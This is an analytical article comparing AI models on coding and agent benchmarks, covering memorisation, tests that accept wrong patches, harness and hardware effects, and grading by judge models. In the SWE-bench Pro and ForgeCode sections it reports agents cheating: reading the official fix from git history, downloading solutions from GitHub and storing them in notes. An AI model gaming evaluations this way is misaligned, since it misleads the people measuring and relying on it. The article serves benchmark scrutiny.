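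At Anthropic's reference setting, this removed 8 to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, which was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead remained substantial at every setting. Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, but added that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the more difficult suspect tasks.

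In the same data, the older model, Opus 4.6, had a lower success rate with the suspect tasks included, so it did worse on those tasks than on the rest. One would expect the opposite if it had memorised many of them. This is the most direct evidence about contamination in either of the two models that tied in February, and there is no matching figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Anthropic's method is good at catching copied code, but on the faulty tasks a model needs to remember very little to pass. If it recalls only that pylint's function is called `get_annotation`, it can write the rest of the repair itself, and the patch will look original. Anthropic described one case in which the model built and tested its own solution before it seemed to recall the official one. Comparing finished patches can't show how much a remembered detail helped.

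Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the code instead. They renamed files, classes and functions consistently throughout a project, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issue, reordered the functions within files and rewrote some of the code near the bug without changing what it did. The bug and the tests stayed the same. They reasoned that the disguise shouldn't matter much if a model had worked out its repairs from the code it was given.

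It mattered to all four of the models they tried:

| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. On its own, it lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, whereas rewording the issue lowered DeepSeek's score by 2.0 points and did not lower the other two. Agents also needed many more steps. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to arrive at the same patch.

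Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small relative of Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost the most, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leaks. Its loss would probably have been smaller on the full set. To find the 300 tasks, the researchers gave the models each task's ID and revealed its description piece by piece, while human experts noted any details the models added that had not yet been revealed. Each model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

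The disguise could have lowered scores just by making the code harder to understand, for example by replacing the descriptive class name `QuerySet` with `LedgerSuite`. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that it could not have seen because they were written after its release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

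That result supports their explanation, but it rests on only 19 tasks. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would have been only four or five successes, a difference that chance could easily hide. The losses also combine the effects of contamination, which is remembering the fix for a particular issue, and useful expertise, such as knowing where Django keeps its database code. The losses of 6 to 14 points are best read as the value of both together to these four models.

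Older studies found similar problems. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that models could recall the paths of files in the benchmark up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for files from elsewhere. It also cites a 2024 manual check by Aleithan and colleagues, which found that 32.67% of successful patches were for issues whose text or comments already contained the solution. An agent can benefit from those solutions without having memorized anything.

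### Tests that accept wrong repairs

Faulty tests can also make scores too high. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original programmers changed in their pull request. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on the passing patches of three agents. They found that 7.8% of these patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

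Wang and colleagues then looked for wrong patches that even the full set of tests would miss. They gave a language model the agent's patch and the gold patch and asked it to write a test that one would pass and the other fail. The model produced such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From this they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were incorrect and that the errors inflated scores by about 6 points.

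One of their examples shows how such a patch can pass the tests. SymPy refuses to create points with imaginary coordinates. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, it also refused to create ordinary points, because the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number returned an unevaluated expression, which Python treated as true. The gold patch checks explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the user's error message and passed the tests, but it also let SymPy create points with imaginary coordinates.

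Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, arrived at a much larger number. They used GPT-5 to write additional tests for parts of the code that a repair affects but the existing tests never reach. They also had it write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write tests to catch them. They ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents on the public leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%, and the average agent's score fell by 14.6 points.

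The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. An agent built on Gemini 3 Pro fell from 77.4% to 65.4% but rose from second place to first. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the tests, changed only 10 of the 500 tasks and lowered the same agents' scores by an average of 0.7 points, so the estimate depends heavily on how thoroughly one looks for errors.

It also depends on what counts as an error. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the gold patch, and they corrected those tests. Leaving out those tasks reduces the average loss to 11.2 points. Some of the tests they kept are also debatable. In their main example, the task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The gold patch first converts the password to text, but 25 agents' patches don't. All 25 fail the new test, which uses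 a password that isn't text, such as a whole number. A careful programmer would probably handle such passwords, but the issue as they summarise it doesn't require this, and OpenAI's engineers might have called such a test too wide.

The two studies suggest roughly how stricter grading might affect Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. It would fall to about 72% if 11% of the model's 403 passing repairs were wrong, and to about 65% if 19.78% were. Both error rates come from older agents, and a stronger model may make fewer such mistakes. The order of the leading models would be just as uncertain. The top five agents that Yu and colleagues retested lost between 12.0 and 16.6 points, a spread of 4.6, while only 1.3 points separated the five leading models of February 2026. The problem also affects SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered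 agents' scores by 16.5 points on average.

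## Other coding tests and the effect of the harness

SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended in February 2026, grades code changes with the same kind of hidden tests as SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, took the tasks from the history of real software projects. It wanted longer and more realistic tasks than those in SWE-bench Verified, which are all in Python. The public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit.

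To limit contamination, Scale AI drew the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which might discourage companies from training on the code. It also made a private set of 276 tasks from repositories that are not on the public web. Companies can still train on public code despite the licence, so the private set is the stronger defence. In February, the main evidence about contamination in the public set was OpenAI's memory probe, which had found less than in SWE-bench Verified.

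Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 396 tasks on the public set (54.2%), ten fewer than GPT-5.2 (55.6%) and 19 fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex (56.8%). If two models got different results on 110 of the tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be about 1.4 points. GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini would then be one standard error, and GPT-5.3-Codex's a little under two.

### SWE-bench Pro with one setup for every model

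Scale AI also tests models itself, using a standard setup. Morph, a company that makes software for coding agents, copied Scale AI's results in September 2026. The table compares them with the developers' own scores on the public set. Those scores come from Google's table for the first three models and from CAIS for Claude Opus 4.6 and the later GPT-5.4. Figures are percentages.

| Model | Public set, developer's report | Public set, Scale AI | Private set, Scale AI |
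|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 46.1 | 32.2 ± 5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.3 | 43.3 | 18.0 ± 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.6 | 29.9 | 23.8 ± 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 51.9 | 47.1 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 59.1 | 43.4 ± 6.0 |

GPT-5.2 lost almost half its score and went from 1.4 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 16.2 points behind. The copied entry doesn't list a thinking level for GPT-5.2, so a lower level may explain part of the loss. Opus 4.6 went from 0.8 points behind Gemini to 5.8 points ahead.

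Gemini 3 Pro has the same score in both public columns, so Google probably copied it from Scale AI. Google usually tests its own new models, and its 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 8.1 points above Scale AI's result. The 10.9-point improvement between the two models in Google's table may therefore reflect both a better model and a better harness. In Scale AI's runs, the improvement was only 2.8 points on the public set, which could easily be chance, but 14.2 points on the private set, well outside the margins of error.

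All five models scored lower on the private tasks. They may have memorised some of the public tasks, or the private code may be harder. If memorisation were the main cause, newer models should tend to drop more, because they have usually trained on more recent data. In Scale AI's results, the older models mostly dropped more: Claude Sonnet 4 fell by 33.6 points, Gemini 3 Pro by 25.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 13.9 and Opus 4.6 by 4.8. This pattern fits harder code better than memorisation, though both may have contributed.

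CAIS ran the public set with Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model a command line and no special tools. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, which is 3.3 points above Anthropic's own figure. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with Terminus-2 and 54.7% with Codex, OpenAI's harness. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. So Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points when both use Terminus-2 but trails by 4.3 points in the developers' own reports. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano scored 12.4 and 14.7 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2.

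### Leaked fixes and broken tasks

Some agents found the answers to SWE-bench Pro tasks without having memorised them. Git, the program that stores a project's code, also records every change. CAIS found that the original SWE-agent harness restored the files to their earlier state but left the full record in place, so an agent could read the official fix with a git command. An agent with internet access could also download the repaired code from GitHub.

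CAIS now hides the record until grading and blocks GitHub's addresses, but it warns that more powerful models may find other ways around the test. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, introduced similar barriers after finding that most cheating in its tests used the public web and the repository's history. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the history. Google's table has no information about such barriers for any model.

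In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. It had checked the benchmark for contamination in February, and this time it examined the tasks themselves. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this put the number of broken tasks at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

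This estimate covers the whole public set, whereas OpenAI's 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 struggled with. It could be too low, because the 445 tasks that passed the filter received no deeper review. The faults were mostly of the same kinds as in SWE-bench Verified, though some instructions also pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. The engineers named tests that accept incomplete work as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for 4.1%.

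The best public score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks, which must include at least 56 of the 200 that the agents' review counted as broken. Tests that accept incomplete work could account for about 30 of those 56. For the rest, the model must have guessed unstated requirements, recalled them from training or found them in the repository's history. The best score on the private tasks was much lower, at 51.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in mid-September, although Scale AI's list had no Claude model newer than Opus 4.6.

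### Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests whether an agent can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Stanford University and the Laude Institute lead the project, and nearly 100 developers have contributed to it. The benchmark has 89 tasks, 26 of them in software engineering and the others in areas such as system administration, security and data science. One task is to compile CompCert, a compiler for the C language, and another is to convert a statistical program from R to Python.

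*Terminal-Bench*, by Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, describes a benchmark in which each task has its own environment, a human-written solution, a set of tests and a time limit. The tests check only the final state of the environment, so any sequence of commands that produces the right result passes. Snorkel AI, which contributed to the benchmark, writes in *Terminal-Bench 2.0* that the designers chose tasks hard enough to keep the best models below 50%. Version 2.0 was released in November 2025, and several models had passed 50% by the following February.

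Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5% with Terminus-2, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 65.4% and GPT-5.3-Codex at 64.7%. Its 3.1-point lead over Opus is about three of the benchmark's 89 tasks, too few to mean much.

Independent results support ranking Gemini first among these models, by a similarly small margin. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) lists 67.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 64.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 59.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with Terminus-2. The official leaderboard had Opus 4.6 at 62.9% with the same harness, which is 2.5 points below Anthropic's own result, a difference almost as large as Gemini's lead.

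### One model in several harnesses

Google's table lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 64.7% with the Terminus-2 harness and 77.3% with the Codex harness. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench*, a copy of the official leaderboard from 27 April 2026, also gives the lower figure for Terminus-2, and Vals AI's result is within a point of it. Anthropic reports the same 64.7% for an older model, GPT-5.2-Codex, in the Codex harness, but this is a coincidence, not a copying error. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% with Terminus-2, so it gained 7.2 points from the Codex harness, while GPT-5.3-Codex gained 12.6 points, or about 11 tasks.

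The April copy also lists 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex, but with a harness called Droid. An entry called Simple Codex reached 75.1%. The next table shows results for the three leading models of February 2026 in harnesses tested with at least two of them. All figures come from the April copy except Gemini's score with Terminus-2, which comes from Google.

| Harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
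|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 68.5% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.8% | 74.7% | — |
| TongAgents | 80.2% | 71.9% | — |
| ForgeCode | 78.4% | 79.8% | — |
| Droid | — | 69.9% | 77.3% |
| Mux | — | 66.5% | 74.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6 to 12 points from harnesses that other companies built. Snorkel AI's later copy of the leaderboard still lists it at 80.2% with TongAgents. Opus 4.6 gained 4 to 17 points over its official Terminus-2 result. In Google's Terminus-2 row, 3.8 points separate first and third place, so a company that already has one of these models could gain more by changing the harness than by changing the model.

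The ForgeCode row needs caution because Terminal-Bench's maintainers found that the agent had in several instances downloaded a task's solution from the internet and saved it in its own notes. They changed the scores of those attempts to zero. ForgeCode had reached 81.8% with GPT-5.4 in April, but Snorkel AI's later copy of the leaderboard doesn't list it in the top ten, whose lowest score is 77.3%. The TongAgents row also needs caution because its developers submitted the Opus result in February and the Gemini result in March, and they may have improved the harness in between.

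A harness can raise a score by giving the model better tools, but some of the difference between harnesses comes from time limits. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that switching an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus-2 could lower its score by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they allowed more time for each task, so they concluded that the models could do the work with Terminus-2 but ran out of time. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, so the result may not apply in full to GPT-5.3-Codex's 12.6-point difference. It does suggest that a simple harness would hurt performance less for users who can wait than it does under the benchmark's time limits.

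### Effort and hardware

The thinking level can change a score as much as the harness can. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at three effort levels, and it scored 55.1% at low, 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at maximum. It wrote 40% fewer tokens at low effort than at maximum, and 23% fewer at medium. The 10.3-point gap between low and maximum is more than three times Gemini's lead.

Models with equal scores can also differ widely in token use and cost. In Vals AI's tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 67.4%, but 3.5 Flash used ten times as many tokens and cost $1.19 per task, compared with $0.52 for 3.1 Pro. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has argued that tests with a modest limit on computation underestimate what models can do, at least on cybersecurity tasks. The ranking of models may also change with the limit.

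The computer on which the agent works also affects its score. Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power, but testers enforce it differently. Anthropic compared six setups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the same model and harness, and found a 6-point gap between the most and least generous (Segato, 2026, *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*).

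In the strictest setup, the computer stopped a task as soon as it used more than the recommended resources. Technical failures spoiled 5.8% of attempts, often because a brief rise in memory use triggered the stop. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut these failures to 2.1% but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the rescued attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised the success rate by almost 4 more points and let the agents use methods that had been impossible before.

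On a task called `bn-fit-modify`, which model does better can depend on the memory limit. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing several large Python packages, which works if there is plenty of memory but crashes during installation if there isn't. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's basic tools, which takes little memory.

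Segato recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Gemini's 3.1-point lead over Opus 4.6 is barely above that threshold, and the setups are not known to match. Anthropic allowed each task up to three times the recommended resources and kept the standard time limits. Google specified the harness in its table but not the hardware.

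Hardware has less effect on code repair, which needs less memory. On 227 SWE-bench tasks, five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. That increase is still more than seven times the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### What Terminal-Bench 2.1 corrected

In May 2026 the maintainers released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) sorts the problems into three kinds. Nine tasks relied on outside software or websites that had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight gave the agent too few resources for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. In `query-optimize`, for example, the instructions specified a database query in PostgreSQL, but the tests were written for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

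Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12.1 points, but the order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). Because the agents differed widely in strength, a high correlation doesn't guarantee that two agents with close scores are in the right order. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, gained the most, so the faulty tasks may have affected Opus more than Gemini, at least in that harness.

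Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard for version 2.1 has results for several models with both Terminus-2 and their developer's own harness, all from runs by a member of the benchmark's team:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Developer's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% |
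| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% |

The Claude and GPT models all scored higher in their developers' harnesses than in Terminus-2, by 2.7 to 5.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same in both, so its larger gains on version 2.0 depended on which harness replaced Terminus-2.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.1 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro with Terminus-2 but 4.4 points lower with Gemini CLI, Google's harness. Each gap is about two standard errors, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for either. Gemini 3 Pro's score with Terminus-2 was also 17.5 points above the 56.9% Google had reported on version 2.0, a larger rise than any that Buchanan and colleagues found. Something besides the repaired tasks probably changed between the runs, perhaps a setting or the model that Google was serving.

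Newer models have since come close to solving the benchmark. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra 87.3% with the Terminus-2 harness, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% in OpenAI's harness, so the choice between these two harnesses made almost no difference for this model. The maintainers responded with harder tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0, on which the best models scored about 34% at its release.

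### Contest problems and scientific code

The harness has a smaller role in the other two coding tests in Google's table, because they require short programs rather than work in a large repository.

LiveCodeBench Pro takes its problems from Codeforces, a website that holds regular programming contests, and from two other competitions, the ICPC for university teams and the IOI for school pupils. A typical problem sets limits on running time and memory. The model writes a program, and an automatic judge runs it on hidden inputs. A program that gives correct answers too slowly fails, so the model often has to find an efficient algorithm.

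Google reports an Elo rating of 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 2393 for GPT-5.2. Codeforces rates problems and contestants on the same scale, and a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem that matches their rating. If the benchmark's ratings work the same way, Gemini 3.1 Pro would solve about 94% of problems rated 2400, and GPT-5.2 about 49%.

A gap of 494 points is too large for small differences in prompts or hardware to explain. But Gemini's two strongest competitors on Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, have no score in this row. Contest problems also come with a complete specification, whereas much of the difficulty in fixing bugs in Django or pylint is finding the relevant code and working out what the user wants.

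SciCode tests programming for scientific research. It has 80 problems from fields such as physics, chemistry and biology, split into 338 steps. For each step, the model has to write a function, and tests compare its results with those of a solution written by scientists. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59%, the highest in Google's table.

The table doesn't show whether the 59% score is a share of steps or of whole problems. Solving a problem requires getting every step right, so a model that gets 59% of the steps right may solve far fewer than 59% of the problems. The 7-point lead over Opus 4.6 is reasonable evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this kind of code, but the 3-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is weak evidence of improvement.

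### Which differences survive a change of harness

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.2 on command-line work by 14.5 points when both use Terminus-2. Even GPT-5.2's best result in the April copy of the leaderboard, 64.9% with Droid, is below the 67.4% that Vals AI measured for Gemini with the plain harness. On SWE-bench Pro, the comparison depends on who ran the test, since GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the developers' reports and far behind in Scale AI's.

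GPT-5.3-Codex beat Opus 4.6 in all three harnesses they share in the April copy, by 1.8, 7.4 and 8.1 points, though the 1.8-point gap is within the margin of error. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro share only one harness, Terminus-2, where Gemini led by 3 to 4 points. Their best results with other harnesses were 80.2% for Gemini and 78.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex. These gaps are too small to rank the two.

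Gemini's lead over Opus 4.6 varied with the harness, and Opus led on SWE-bench Pro. Gemini led by 3 to 6 points with Terminus-2, depending on which Opus result is used, and by 8.3 points with TongAgents. With Terminus-KIRA, whose developers submitted both results in the same month, it led by 0.1 points. On SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's tests put Opus ahead by 5.8 points on the public tasks and by 14.9 on the private ones. The private result is the strongest evidence for Opus, because the code was not on the public web and the gap is about three and a half standard errors. For work on a company's own code, there was more reason in 2026 to choose Opus 4.6 over Gemini than the near-tie reported by the models' developers on SWE-bench Verified suggested.

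## The APEX-Agents leaderboard

In Google's table, Gemini 3.1 Pro also ranked first on APEX-Agents, the benchmark of long office tasks, with a score of 33.5%. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tests and training data for AI developers, built the benchmark and runs its leaderboard. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, and a judge model grades the work against it.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann et al., 2026) describes 480 tasks from 33 simulated projects, with the tasks split equally between investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. For each project, Mercor assembled a team of professionals, gave them roles such as partner or associate, and had one of them play the customer. The team worked for five to ten days, sending emails, doing research and producing spreadsheets, reports and slides. In one project, consultants plan a wellness company's expansion into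 new countries. The average project contains 166 files, and the agent has to find what it needs among them, with no access to web search.

The professionals then wrote between 8 and 20 tasks for each project. They estimated that an experienced colleague would need 1.8 hours for the average task. As a check, Mercor had other experts do 96 of the tasks from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70 hours for the same tasks. The check also revealed minor faults in the prompt, rubric or labels of one in ten of these tasks, and Mercor corrected such faults throughout the benchmark.

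### A price-to-earnings ratio, from prompt to grade

One task concerns KVUE, the stock-market symbol of the consumer health company Kenvue. The agent has to reply with the company's price-to-earnings ratio, to two decimal places:

$$P/E = \frac{\text{price per share}}{\text{earnings per share}}$$

The hard part is finding the right two numbers to divide. According to the prompt, the price comes from the project's DCF model, a spreadsheet that estimates a company's value from its expected future cash flows. The earnings figure comes from annual accounts dated 23 December 2025. It has to be the diluted figure, which also counts shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options.

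At the start, the agent has only tools for planning and for finding other tools. It might add a file browser and a spreadsheet reader, then look for the DCF model and read the implied share price. Next it would open the accounts, find the diluted earnings per share, divide the price by the earnings in code and submit the result. If the price were $24 and the earnings $0.75 (invented figures), the answer would be 32.00. An agent that used the market price or the undiluted earnings would get a plausible but wrong answer and receive no credit. An agent that hasn't finished after 250 steps also fails. Vidgen and colleagues found that agents that run this long are usually stuck in a loop.

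The judge model receives the prompt, the reply, a log of any files the agent changed, and one criterion from the rubric. It marks the criterion met or not met and adds a short explanation. The KVUE task probably has one criterion, the correct ratio, because many banking tasks require a single value. The judge isn't given the agent's steps, so it would pass a lucky guess and fail a careful analysis with a slip in the last line.

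In 422 of the 480 tasks, as in the KVUE task, the agent has to reply with a message. In the other 58, it has to create or edit a spreadsheet, document or presentation, and agents did worse on these. GPT-5.2 scored 7.2 points lower on them than on the message tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored 4.9 points lower. The overall score therefore mostly measures whether an agent can work out the right answer from a large folder, and is weak evidence of its ability to produce a finished report or slide deck.

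The average task has about four criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. Mercor's experts included only criteria that a complete answer must meet. In January, the best agent met 39.5% of the criteria on the average task but passed 24.0% of the tasks.

### Testing the judge

Vidgen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, at a low thinking level, as the judge. To test it, experts graded three models' answers to 60 tasks without seeing the judge's grades, making 747 decisions. The judge's grades matched 736 of these, or 98.5%. The judge wrongly failed 4 of the 212 criteria that the experts marked as met and wrongly passed 7 of the other 535.

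Such errors add up when an answer has to meet every criterion. If the judge wrongly marked 1.9% of met criteria as unmet, each independently of the others, it would fail about 7% of fully correct answers to tasks with four criteria. The real share may be smaller, because the judge made no mistakes on the experts' reference answers to all 480 tasks. It may err mainly on unusually worded answers. Vidgen and colleagues advise caution about gaps of less than 1 point, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Opus 4.6 by 3.7 points.

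Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the competing models, so it graded its own work. Experts had also graded that work on 84 of the criteria, and Gemini 3 Flash wrongly passed one of them. This 1.2% error rate is similar to the rate for the other models, but with only 84 criteria, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 6%.

If every failed answer lacked just one criterion, a 6% rate could add about 4 points to a score near 30%, as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead. This is an extreme case, since at least 40% of each model's attempts met no criterion, and exact figures leave a judge little room for favouritism. But the experts made this check before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is only indirect evidence of how a Gemini judge treats that model's answers.

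### From 18.4% to 33.5%

Vidgen and colleagues ran each of eight models on every task eight times and averaged the results to get Pass@1. Pass@8 is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in eight attempts, and Pass^8 is the share that it solved all eight times. The table lists the two scores that Google added in February, followed by the January results of the six commercial models. The margins are half the width of the 95% confidence intervals.

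| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 | Mean share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.5% | — | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.8% | — | — | — |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% ± 3.3 | 36.7% | 13.4% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% ± 3.2 | 40.0% | 11.0% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% ± 2.9 | 34.0% | 8.8% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% ± 2.7 | 37.3% | 6.5% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% ± 3.0 | 31.0% | 7.7% | 32.9% |
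| Grok 4 | 15.2% ± 2.5 | 32.9% | 4.7% | 30.3% |

The other two models, both open-weight, scored below 5%. Gemini 3 Flash came first but used about 5.3 million tokens per attempt, eight times as many as Gemini 3 Pro and five times as many as GPT-5.2.

Google lists the same 18.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 23.0% for GPT-5.2, so it most likely took these scores from Mercor. But Google labels the GPT-5.2 column "xhigh", while Vidgen and colleagues ran the model at the lower "high" setting. GPT-5.2 might have scored higher at xhigh. The "Max" label for Opus 4.6 may be wrong in the same way. Mercor's download page for the tasks, *APEX–Agents*, mentions both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 as new on the leaderboard and gives "high" as the company's usual setting. High is the top thinking level for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the comparison may have slightly favoured that model.

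Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 72 more tasks per run than Gemini 3 Pro, a rise of 15.1 points. Chance can't plausibly explain a rise of more than six standard errors, but the way Mercor wrote the tasks may explain part of it. The professionals who drafted the tasks could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and then revise them to make them harder. Those three models finished within 0.1 points of each other, about 5 points behind GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which the professionals didn't use.

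If the professionals kept revising tasks until Gemini 3 Pro failed, its score is lower than it would be on ordinary tasks of this kind, and some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain comes from not being used this way. Grok 4 wasn't used this way either and still scored only 15.2%, so the selection of hard tasks can't explain the whole ranking. The selection should matter less when comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Opus 4.6, since the professionals used an older model from each family.

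### Is the lead over Opus 4.6 real?

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Opus 4.6 by about 18 tasks. The published margins of error for single models are about 3 points, and they would be slightly wider for scores near 30%. If the two results are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the lead is about 1.5 standard errors. Assuming no prior opinion about which model is better, there is about a 93% chance that Gemini was better at these tasks. The lead is much firmer evidence than the 0.2-point gap on SWE-bench Verified, but it falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

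A paired test could settle the matter. Vidgen and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts the tasks that only one of two models solved and asks how often chance would split them so unevenly between equally good models. The answer is the p-value, and the usual threshold is 0.05. These are some of their January comparisons:

| Comparison | Gap in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 over Grok 4 | 3.2 | 0.050 |
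| Gemini 3 Pro over Grok 4 | 3.2 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5.2 over Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.6 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.2 over Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.2 over GPT-5 | 4.7 | 0.0002 |

A gap of 3.7 points is larger than the gaps that narrowly missed the threshold and smaller than those that cleared it. The size of the gap alone doesn't determine statistical significance. In the last row, GPT-5.2 led GPT-5 by about as much as it led Opus 4.5, but the p-value was far smaller, probably because the two OpenAI models tend to solve the same tasks, so their results differ on fewer of them. Google's totals aren't enough to run the test for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6.

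### Ability and consistency

Two agents with the same Pass@1 can be very different to work with. If one agent always solves the same quarter of the tasks and never solves the rest, its Pass@1, Pass@8 and Pass^8 are all 25%. An agent with a 25% chance on every task also has a Pass@1 of 25%, but it would solve about 90% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts and almost none of them all eight times. The second agent is more able and would suit a user who can recognise a good answer among eight. A user who can't check the work would be better off with the first, once they know which tasks it can do.

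The January results include a milder case of this. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 tied at 18.4%. Gemini 3 Pro solved more tasks at least once (179 against 163), but Opus 4.5 was more dependable, solving 42 tasks every time against 31 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google gave only Pass@1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from new ability. At 33.5%, the model passed about 161 tasks in an average run. That is fewer than the 179 that Gemini 3 Pro had solved at least once, so in principle the whole gain could have come from greater consistency on tasks that the older model sometimes solved.

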